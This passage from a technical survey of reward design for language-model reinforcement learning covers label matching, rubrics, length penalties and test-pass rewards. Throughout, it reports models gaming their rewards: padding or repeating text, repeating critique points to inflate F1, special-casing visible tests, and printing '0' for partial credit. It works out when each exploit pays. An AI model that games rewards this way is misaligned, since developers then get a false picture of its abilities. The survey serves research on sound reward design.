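| $P_3$ | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
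| $P_2$ | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| $P_1$ | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers but lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points in the single runs. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained, since supervised training on the same data reached only 62.84. Lian and colleagues recommend $P_2$ or $P_3$ because the strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate. The repeated runs don't show which of the two is better.

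The small loss in score is weak evidence of whether the answers got worse, because the test uses the same synonym-merging measure as the reward. Under that measure, dropping redundant words doesn't raise the score. The paper also records only whether each model wrote overlong answers, not how many words it used, so readers can't tell how large the problem was or how much of it remained.

The penalties make guessing less worthwhile. Suppose a fifth word is added to the careful answer, which has three matches among four words, and all five words belong to different categories. Without a penalty, the fifth word is worth adding if it has more than a 37.5% chance of matching. Under $P_3$, the chance must exceed about 92%. Under $P_1$ and $P_2$, the fifth word lowers the reward even if it is certain to match, so these penalties discourage correct words as well as redundant ones.

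The logarithmic version, normally the mildest of the three penalties, becomes the harshest when the person gave only one label. In that case $\log h$ is zero, so the formula as published gives no reward to any answer with two or more words.

Some overproduction seems to have persisted despite the penalties. On four sentiment tests, where the correct answer is either positive or negative, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than the version without it. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model adding finer emotional terms where a simple label would be enough.

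### Matching a list the model wrote itself

Matching a list is also a poor reward if the model writes both lists being compared. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same work, had the model reason before answering and tested several rewards separately. One of them measured the agreement between the emotion words in the reasoning and those in the answer. This reward used no human labels, so the model could earn it by naming the same wrong emotions in both places.

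Training on this reward lowered the test score from 62.52 to 57.55. Rewards for matching human labels raised it to 63.35 when the grader checked the answer, and to 64.98 when it checked the reasoning. The earlier paper mentions reward hacking as a possible explanation. The later one says only that the model had already learned to keep its reasoning and answer consistent, which would explain why the score didn't improve but not why it fell by five points.

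### Critiques that match a reviewer's

Matches are harder to grade when the items are arguments rather than single words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, studies generative reward models. Such a model reads two answers to the same prompt, writes a critique and picks the better answer. Its choices can then serve as rewards for training other models.

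Developers usually reward these models only for choosing correctly. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues compared model critiques with human ones and found that flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a seven-billion-parameter model's. They therefore added a reward for critiques that make the same points as a human reviewer.

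To choose a measure, they labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and tested which measure agreed best with the labels. A language model extracted the points from each critique and compared them with the reviewer's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and all points included, recall agreed with 46 of the 49 labels, F1 with 42 and precision with 39. When Gemini judged the critiques directly, without the reviewer's points, it agreed with 36.

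Recall was the most accurate measure in this test, but it failed as a reward. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because its 49 critiques came from models that weren't rewarded for making more points. A perfect grader would have had the same problem, since every point that happened to match really was on the reviewer's list.

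Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and counted only the core points, using the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the grader. This worked until they trained for longer. Late in training, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long and the reward for critiques rose implausibly, while its choices became less accurate.

This failure does come from the grader, since a careful one would count a repeated point once. The reward in the final method is

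$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on critiques. Suppose the reviewer made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33, which earns no bonus. If the model states the matching point three more times and the grader counts every copy, precision becomes 4/7 and F1 rises to 0.53. The critique now earns the full bonus without a new idea.

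To address this, Wang and colleagues instructed the grader to check first whether the model repeats the same arguments. They give no figures for either hack or for the effect of this instruction. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so they trained a second grader to predict the reward for that data. They don't say which grader wrongly rewarded the repetition.

The finished reward seems to help, though by less than the paper reports. The paper gives an average accuracy over seven test sets of 64.8% for the full method and 61.6% without the reward for critiques. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. The same correction reduces the benefit of withholding the bonus from wrong choices to 0.6 points.

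### Rubrics as weighted lists

For open-ended work such as stories or medical advice, designers can write a list of qualities that a good answer should have. This list is a rubric. In the simplest form, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. As with Clay and colleagues' milestones, each criterion counts only once, so a rubric reward is much harder to inflate than a plain count.

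Even with a perfect judge, a model can exploit a rubric. When the reward is a weighted sum, the model can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. If advice to seek emergency care has a weight of 5, an explanation of the cause 3 and a list of side effects 2, an answer that omits only the emergency advice scores 0.5, the same as an answer that gives only that advice. A criterion can also be too easy to meet. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health criterion that checks whether a response lists all side effects of any suggested treatment. A response that suggests no treatment arguably meets it.

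A common alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and have it return one score between 0 and 1. The judge weights the criteria itself, and nobody can see which ones contributed to the score. Motwani and colleagues use this method as their baseline, under the name Rubrics as Rewards.

### What a fixed rubric did to short stories

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction. Their rubric had 13 criteria, including plot coherence, emotional resonance and originality. Under the baseline reward, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that an outside judge preferred to the untrained model's did not consistently increase.

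They also measured how often the stories repeated sequences of words. A lower score means less repetition.

| Model | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.51 |
| Trained on the plain rubric reward | 13.58 |
| Trained with their method | 7.52 |

The plain rubric reward raised repetition by 18%, while the paper's method lowered it by 35%. Some stories from the baseline also contained stray symbols or non-English words. One story's opening sentence had a string of punctuation marks in place of the number of years a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

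Both defects suggest that the model fooled its judge. The rubric included a criterion for clear and controlled prose, which a competent judge would not have marked as met when symbols interrupted a sentence. Motwani and colleagues also describe repetition as exploiting a judge that fails to detect it. However, the scores have no error ranges, and the stray symbols appeared only in some stories.

The damage was also limited. On FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, the baseline still beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition of reward hacking that requires the trained model to do worse than the original, so this case would not count.

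A separate experiment suggests that the problem comes from the list rather than the judge. Motwani and colleagues trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. If the evaluation judge's scores were accurate, these models actually improved on the rewarded quality and neglected the others.

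### One criterion at a time

Their method changes the reward in two ways. First, it starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. Second, the judge, a frozen copy of the untrained model, compares the eight stories written for a prompt in pairs, one criterion at a time, instead of scoring each story. A story's reward on each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins.

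The argument for judging criteria separately is that a single verdict dilutes each of them. If one criterion makes up a share $\alpha$ of the judge's overall impression, a difference between two stories on that criterion is multiplied by $\alpha$ before it affects the verdict. Motwani and colleagues show that, when the two stories are about evenly matched, the verdict carries $\alpha^2$ times as much information about the difference as a comparison on that criterion alone. With 13 equally weighted criteria, the verdict carries 1/169 as much.

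They tested the two changes separately on fiction. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, they tested only the gradual introduction of criteria separately.

| Reward | FictionBench, wins against untrained model | HealthBench, improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, scores | 57.5% | 8.26% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7% | 13.40% |
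| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.60% |

For fiction, nearly all of the improvement came from replacing scores with comparisons. Adding criteria gradually made differences of two and four points, which could be chance, since each win rate comes from 280 comparisons over only 20 prompts. For health questions, adding criteria gradually produced most of the gain, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to verify, so a judge can score an answer reliably without comparing it to another.

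This fits the distinction between the two kinds of failure. The judge's scores are the weak point when the criteria are matters of taste, while reducing the whole list to one number loses more when they are concrete. The repetition scores don't help settle this, because the paper reports them only for the baseline and the full method.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the full method. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare its stories with those of a model trained on the plain rubric reward.

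Comparisons prevent the eight stories from all rising to the maximum score together, because one story can win only if another loses. They don't make the judge harder to fool, since a trick that works on it will win comparisons too. They also require many more judgements, because once all 13 criteria are active, eight stories need 364 comparisons per prompt, whereas the plain rubric reward needs eight scores.

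## Rewards and limits on length

Length is also a count, and a model can raise it just by writing more. Developers sometimes reward longer reasoning because hard problems tend to need it. They also limit length because every token costs money and the output has to fit in a fixed window. Rewarding length encourages padding, and limiting it can make a model stop too early or continue past the point where grading stops.

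### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, began with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had both already learned to imitate the long reasoning of a larger model. The reasoning grew during training until it reached the context window's limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell because many solutions ran out of room before they reached an answer.

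To control this growth, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that depends on both length and correctness. Correct answers earn more than wrong ones, and short correct answers earn more than long ones. Among wrong answers the order is reversed, so that the model thinks for longer when it is likely to fail. For a response of length $L$ and a limit of $L_{\max}$, the reward is

$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

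where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ is the reward as the length approaches the limit. (The paper's own formula swaps these two values, which contradicts its definitions.) In most experiments the reward fell from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rose from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that hit the limit got −10.

| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
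|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

Lengthening a response from 25% to 75% of the limit lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.71 and raises the reward for a wrong one by 7.07. A wrong answer receives this increase even if the added text is useless, although the designers hoped the model would use the extra length to find the right answer.

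The formula also shows how often useless text is worth adding. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of being right and more text doesn't change it. If $c$ stands for $(1 + \cos(\pi L/L_{\max}))/2$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer, the expected reward is

$$p(1 + c) - 10(1-p)c = p + c(11p - 10)$$

When $p$ is below 10/11, the term in brackets is negative, so the expected reward rises as $c$ falls. The model can therefore raise its expected reward by padding on any problem it solves less than about 91% of the time, as long as it stops before the limit.

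The cosine reward still made length and training accuracy more stable than the plain reward did, and the trained model did better on benchmarks. When Yeo and colleagues changed the constants so that longer correct answers earned more than shorter ones, the length of the reasoning exploded. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made the reasoning longer, which they interpret as a kind of learned risk aversion. The cause may be the rescaling of advantages, which makes differences in length matter more when the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is small. The break-even point of 91% doesn't explain the effect, because it stays the same when the reward for every correct answer changes by the same amount.

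### A penalty on repeated tokens

With enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions, as models also do when they are rewarded for each step. Yeo and colleagues counted uses of the word "alternatively" as a rough measure of how often the model tried another approach, and the count fell. They found that the cosine reward increased length more when training accuracy was low, as expected from the calculation above.

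They responded with an n-gram penalty, where an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens. They set $n$ to 40, and the program works as follows:

1. Record the first 40 tokens of the output as a sequence.
2. Move forward by one token and take the next sequence of 40.
3. If the same sequence has already appeared in the output, give each of its 40 tokens a reward of −0.05.
4. Record the sequence and repeat from step 2 until the end of the output.

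The first appearance of a sequence isn't penalized, and a token that belongs to several repeated sequences gets the −0.05 only once. Copying a passage of 100 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 5. In these runs, which had a limit of 14,336 generated tokens, the cosine reward for a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.0011 per extra token, so the penalty for a copied token is about 45 times the most that token can add. The penalty doesn't apply to repetition in different words, or to a single copy of a passage shorter than 40 tokens.

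Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole output, presumably because the model could then learn where it had gone wrong. A single deduction at the end lowers the return for sound reasoning as much as for repeated text. The researchers could reward individual tokens because they trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies.

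Even when repetition penalties apply to individual tokens, training also penalizes sound reasoning that came before the repetition, unless a discount factor reduces the weight of distant penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later keeps 37% of its value, and one 1,000 tokens later keeps almost none. The next table shows accuracy with different discount factors on the repetition penalty and no discount on the cosine reward.

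| Discount factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 (no discount) | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

The mild discount gave the best result on three of the four benchmarks, but the stronger one did better than no discount only on MATH-500. More precise credit assignment therefore seems to help, up to a point. When the cosine reward was discounted as well, with both factors at 0.99, accuracy fell below its starting level on all four benchmarks, and the model kept abandoning approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer.

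Yeo and colleagues also compared cosine-reward runs with and without the repetition penalty. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better benchmark results, so at least some of the reasoning in the other run was unnecessary.

### Does rewarding length always lead to repetition?

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used the cosine reward to train a 32-billion-parameter medical model, which also began to repeat phrases. Their penalty measures how many of the output's three-word sequences are repeats and applies only above a threshold. Ordinary medical prose often repeats three-word phrases, so some tolerance makes sense, but it also lets the model add some padding without penalty. They trained with GRPO, which in its usual form gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the penalty could not single out the repeated words.

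Around step 526, the model began to put asterisks around nearly every word and add meaningless filler. It recovered with further training. Adly and colleagues credit their combination of rewards for the recovery, though one run isn't enough to tell which part helped.

The best evidence against the idea that length rewards lead to repetition comes from Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They trained models on mathematics problems without checking the answers at all. A response earned 1 for a properly formatted answer, plus a reward for length that rose and then fell. With $x$ as the length divided by the maximum and $p$ as the position of the peak, the length reward was

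$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

With $p$ at its usual setting of 0.5, a response at half the maximum length earned 1, one at three quarters of the maximum earned 0.5, and one at the maximum earned −1.

The measure of repetition was the length of the longest passage that appeared twice, divided by the length of the response. This share was high at first, mostly because the untrained model wrote its final answer over and over. It dropped sharply within 15 steps and stayed low for the rest of the roughly 100 training steps. Responses grew by 14% in the later stages, while accuracy improved.

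This result probably depends on the shape of the reward. Past the peak, more text lowers the reward, so a model that already writes medium-length solutions gains little by padding them. The cosine reward, by contrast, increases with the length of a wrong answer almost up to the limit. When Xin and colleagues combined a reward for correct answers with one that rose steadily with length, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses by step 54. A low average can also hide repetition on a few problems. The paper includes one response that repeatedly solves the same equation, and warns that models may exploit length rewards in this way.

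It is also unclear how much the length reward helped. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 56.8% with the format and length rewards together, 51.6% with the format reward alone and 53.0% with a reward for correct answers. But a version of the length reward made of straight lines, with the same peak and nearly the same shape, reached only 51.0%. Xin and colleagues take this to mean that the exact shape doesn't matter, but it could equally mean that the length reward added little and that chance explains much of the difference.

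### A search tool that kept hitting its limit

A limit on length can fail when the grader can't detect that the model has exceeded it. *CoRe* (Wen et al., 2026) describes such a case at TikTok. (CoRe is unrelated to *Core*, the method for evaluating factual precision.) When someone searches shortly after watching a video, a seven-billion-parameter model rewrites the query to reflect what the person probably wants. The reward is roughly the rewrite's average relevance to videos that people clicked divided by its average relevance to videos they ignored, as scored by the relevance model that ranks videos in the live product.

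In a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them hit the limit of 30 tokens, while the measures based on the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes:

- The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, as it would in the live product. A rewrite that ran into the limit could therefore score as well as one that ended properly.
- Within the limit, the model learned to hedge by naming several things the person might want. The relevance model slightly favours overlapping words, and clicked videos tend to cover more topics than ignored ones, so hedging raised the top of the ratio more than the bottom.

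They multiplied the original reward by two penalties:

$$R = R_{\text{base}} \times \min\left(\frac{25}{L}, 1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,s}$$

Here $L$ is the length in tokens, and $s$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 if it ended by itself. The first penalty targets hedging, and the second makes the reward depend on whether the rewrite overran the limit. Both are small, so a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens keeps about 97% (0.991 × 0.98) of its original reward.

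Such a small loss can matter because training depends on how the rewrites rank. The system samples 30 rewrites per query and trains the model to prefer the best two over the worst two, provided the gap is large enough, so losing 3% can change which rewrites are chosen. If the limit cut off all 30, they would share both penalties and the ranking would not change, so the method needs some rewrites that still end on their own.

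Wen and colleagues trained two versions on the same week of data and tested both on the next week's.

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked videos, relative to random ones | 11.38 | 11.83 |

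The 1.3% rise in the main reward is weak evidence of better rewrites. The paper defines this reward to include the penalties, and triggering them less often would be enough to raise it by about 1.3%. The last two measures exclude the penalties and still rose by 4% to 5%. These gains are more convincing, since the relevance model gives hedged rewrites higher scores and the second version presumably hedged less. But 38% of rewrites still hit the limit, and the comparison covers only one week.

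The reward was improving at the time, so Wen and colleagues noticed this problem only because they also tracked length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit. They now reject any new version whose length or cut-off rate falls outside a set range, even if its reward has improved.

### A hard limit and a gradual one

Most training runs stop a response when it reaches a maximum length. A mathematics solution that gets cut off has no final answer, so it normally gets the same reward as a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, argues that this adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning gets a low reward just for being long. The researchers first tried leaving these responses out of the update, which made training more stable.

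It then introduced a gradual penalty, called soft overlong punishment:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The maximum $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens, and the ramp $L_{\text{cache}}$ covered the last 4,096, so the penalty began after 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway along the ramp and gets

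$$\frac{16{,}384 - 18{,}432}{4{,}096} = -0.5$$

The training program adds this penalty of −0.5 to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of that length earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns −1.5.

With the ramp, the reward still drops by about 2 at the length limit. Under the hard limit, a correct solution that finishes just in time earns 1, and one that gets cut off earns −1. With the ramp, the same two solutions earn about 0 and −2. This drop disappears only if the algorithm leaves cut-off responses out of the update. But the ramp also lowers the reward gradually before the limit, so the model can learn from the difference in reward between responses of 17,000 and 19,000 tokens. The section "Why a jump in the reward invites exploitation" covers the general argument about sudden drops.

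*DAPO* reports accuracy on AIME 2024 as it added each technique to a GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Technique added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% |
| Leaving cut-off responses out of the update | 36% |
| Letting rare tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41% |
| Giving every token equal weight | 42% |
| Skipping problems that all responses get right or all get wrong | 50% |

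Leaving out the cut-off responses raised accuracy twice as much as the ramp did. AIME has 30 problems, so the ramp's gain of three points means about one more problem solved. Each accuracy is an average over 32 attempts at the test, but there seems to be only one training run per technique. Each technique's effect may also depend on those added before it.

The original GRPO also affects length because it weights responses equally, averaging the update over each response's tokens first. An advantage of −1 therefore has a tenth as much influence on each token in a 10,000-token response as in a 1,000-token one. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and this averaging weakened the updates that would have discouraged them. Rambling can therefore persist under GRPO even if no part of the reward favours length.

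The ramp worked poorly for Adly and colleagues, who tried it on Gazal-R1 before switching to the cosine reward. The average response fell from 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. Some of the short responses were poorly written and contained what looked like invented content, and the researchers concluded that the penalty was too blunt. They tried setting the maximum length to four times and to twice the penalty threshold, and both settings led to similar response lengths.

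The penalty's formula doesn't explain responses this short. The maximum can't have been below the initial average of 1,428 tokens, so even with the 4:1 ratio the ramp began at 357 tokens or later. Shortening a response from 357 tokens to 245 therefore didn't reduce the penalty. The model seems to have learned a general habit of brevity that went further than the reward required. Its reinforcement learning data consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, which probably made this easier, since a short response can still pick the right letter.

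### What happens near a token budget

Developers also set token budgets when a model is in use, and a response that runs out of tokens usually fails. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, with a budget of 512 tokens. Responses that finished within the budget were correct 99.0% of the time, and those cut off were correct 31.8% of the time. The 31.8% figure relies on techniques that recover an answer from unfinished text. With a budget of 128 tokens, almost none of the unfinished responses contained an answer. Part of the gap in accuracy exists because harder problems need longer responses and would have more errors even without a budget.

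*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats running out of tokens as a third outcome, separate from a right or wrong answer. A training reward that gives wrong and unfinished answers the same value doesn't distinguish between them, although a wrong answer calls for better reasoning and an unfinished one might need only a larger token budget.

Models adapt to a length limit during training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses ran over the limit at first, and the share declined as training continued. The paper describes the limit as an implicit pressure against long responses, which may also discourage reasoning that would have succeeded with more tokens. But a larger window isn't always better. Yeo and colleagues trained their model with windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of examples for each. The 8,000-token model did best, perhaps because learning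 to use a longer window takes more training.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows the trade-off for a model that makes decisions requiring calculation. A length penalty that began at 512 tokens cut the model's reasoning roughly in half but reduced its accuracy on pairs of test questions to 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of responses reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing. When the penalty began at 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of responses failed to finish.

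### Guessing early to save tokens

A penalty on every token can give a quick guess a higher average reward than a careful answer. Suppose a model is right half the time after 50 tokens and 90% of the time after 2,000. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0003, the guess averages 0.485 and the careful answer 0.30. In this example, guessing has the higher average reward whenever the penalty per token is above about 0.0002.

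The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this failure in a model that suggests search queries. Under a fixed length penalty, the model eventually stopped reasoning, and its queries became unrelated to the input. The report also advises against rewarding an exact target length, since a model can fill the remaining space with repetition. It recommends discouraging only reasoning that the request doesn't need, and rewarding brevity only if the query is still good.

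*HMPO* (2026) builds this condition into the formula by multiplying the reward for accuracy by a reward for brevity:

$$R_{\text{token}} = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\ \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi L}{2b}\right) + \lambda\right) & \text{if the answer is correct and } 0 < L < b \\[1.5ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is a budget that adapts during training, and $\lambda$ sets the fraction of the accuracy reward that a correct answer keeps as its length approaches $b$. A short wrong answer earns nothing, so brevity alone isn't rewarded, but short guesses can still earn reward if they are often right. The formula also introduces a sudden drop in reward at the budget. A correct answer just under the budget earns about $\lambda$ times the accuracy reward, while one that reaches it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. This could discourage the model from solving problems that need longer answers.

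Designers can also vary the length penalty with difficulty. Pan and colleagues describe Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates how hard a prompt is from the share of rollouts that solve it and penalizes length more on easier prompts. This protects long reasoning on hard problems, but it also leaves the model freer to pad its answers to them, and Yeo and colleagues found repetition on hard problems.

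*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) proposes giving a model several problems with one shared hard limit on length and rewarding the share it answers correctly. Suppose there are four problems, and more reasoning on the first raises its chance of success by 0.2. If all four answers still fit, the expected reward rises by 0.05. If the extra text pushes out an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward falls by 0.10 overall. Extra tokens are therefore penalized only when they displace another answer, while a per-token penalty applies to all of them. The argument is mathematical and relies on a simplified model of how responses fill the available length. The method also does not discourage padding when there is room to spare.

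Length penalties may not change how long a model normally reasons. *The Halt Vector* (2026) compared several of them, including budgets set separately for each problem. During training, shorter responses had clearly higher advantages and the budgets fell by 30% to 60%, but in use the model reasoned for as long as one trained without those budgets. The penalties shortened only the longest responses. According to the paper, this happens because a single reward for a 5,000-token response gives the algorithm very little information about where the model should have stopped. Yeo and colleagues reduced the same problem by penalising the repeated tokens themselves, but a program can find repetition much more easily than the point where further reasoning stops being useful.

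## Rewards for passing tests and other pass marks

A grader can test code by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Test results are closer to what developers want to measure than a count of words or tokens, since a program that passes well-chosen tests usually works. Developers still have to decide how much to reward a program that passes only some tests, and a model may find ways to pass without solving the problem.

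### Three rewards for the same ten tests

If a program passes $P$ of a task's $T$ tests, the reward can be the count, the share, or all or nothing:

$$R_{\text{count}} = P \qquad R_{\text{share}} = \frac{P}{T} \qquad R_{\text{all}} = 1 \text{ if } P = T, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The table applies them to a task with ten tests. A program that special-cases the visible tests recognises their inputs and returns stored answers, so it fails on any other input.

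| Program | One point per test | Share passed | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest attempt that passes nine | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Special-cases the visible tests, all ten visible | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Special-cases the visible tests, three visible | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the model can see all ten tests, special-casing gets a higher reward than the honest attempt under all three formulas, and the gap is widest under all or nothing. If it can see only three, the honest attempt gets three times the reward of special-casing under the count and the share, and both programs get 0 under all or nothing. Hiding most of the tests therefore does more to prevent special-casing than the choice of formula does.

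Developers set the number of tests, so a model can't pass more of them just by writing more. This makes a test count safer in this respect than a count of facts or reasoning steps. For a single task, the count is the share of tests passed multiplied by the number of tests, and GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes that factor. Rewarding the count differs from rewarding the share only when a batch mixes tasks with different numbers of tests and the algorithm doesn't rescale the advantages.

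The choice between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward matters more. Suppose four programs for the same task pass 9, 3, 3 and 3 of 10 tests, and only the last three special-case the visible tests. An all-or-nothing reward gives all four programs 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives the first program an advantage of +0.45 relative to the group's average reward, and the others −0.15. In Prime Intellect's writing experiment, a rule similar to all or nothing left the visible reward near zero, and the hidden reward dominated training.

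But if the four programs pass 3, 0, 0 and 0 tests, a reward for the share of tests passed reinforces the special-casing in the first program. After division by the standard deviation, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a fully correct program would get if the other three failed every test.

Partial credit may also help less than it appears to. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding the share of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, across several base models and algorithms, including GRPO. Rewarding the share gave the models a signal on problems that none of their programs solved, but it did not reliably improve their final performance. According to the paper, this is because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress towards a correct program, and because partly correct programs in the same group can push the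 update in conflicting directions. For example, a program whose algorithm is too slow may pass nine tests with small inputs and fail the tenth, which has a large input. It would earn 90% of the full reward, although the model would have to start again with a different algorithm.

### Credit for code that merely runs

Some developers also reward code that passes no tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses stages to teach a model to produce working output first:

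| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code doesn't parse | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

Under this reward, a program that prints a single character earns 0.6, and one that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.96. Printing something is worth more than passing all the tests. An ambitious program that is either fully correct or crashes earns more on average than the single-character program only if it has a better than even chance of being correct.

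*Agnostics* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 4B exploited a much smaller reward of this kind while learning to write programs in Lua. The model earned 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. The model often called its program a draft and ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0". It scored below the paper's comparison model on two test sets, and the gap was especially wide on problems from the same source as its training data.

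A short calculation shows when giving up has the higher expected reward. Suppose a real attempt is correct with probability $s$, stops with an error with probability $c$, and otherwise finishes with a wrong answer. Its expected reward is

$$s + 0.2\,(1 - s - c)$$

which is less than the guaranteed 0.2 whenever $s < c/4$. On problems where errors are more than four times as common as correct solutions, printing "0" earns more than trying. These are the hard problems that partial credit was supposed to help with.

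### A reward per test for a terminal agent

Partial credit has worked better on long tasks with many separate requirements. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent of the same name at Tencent to work in a Linux terminal. A task might require it to find a defect in a program, repair it and prove that the repair works. The agent started from a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. In each turn it issues commands and reads their output, and it can take more than 300 turns on a task. A set of checks then tests the result.

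Many tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given most attempts 0. Yang and colleagues used the number of checks passed:

$$R = \frac{P}{20}$$

The denominator is the same for every task, so the reward depends on the number of checks passed rather than the share. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues gave harder tasks more checks and intended each check to represent a similar amount of work, though they describe this as an approximate principle. Completing the median task, which has only four checks, earns 0.2, less than passing half the checks in a task with 20.

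The agent doesn't choose its tasks, so it can't exploit this difference directly. The training algorithm, PPO, also uses a second model to predict the reward for each attempt, so a large task doesn't automatically produce positive advantages. But the rewards for good and bad attempts differ more on large tasks, so those tasks have more influence over the updates.

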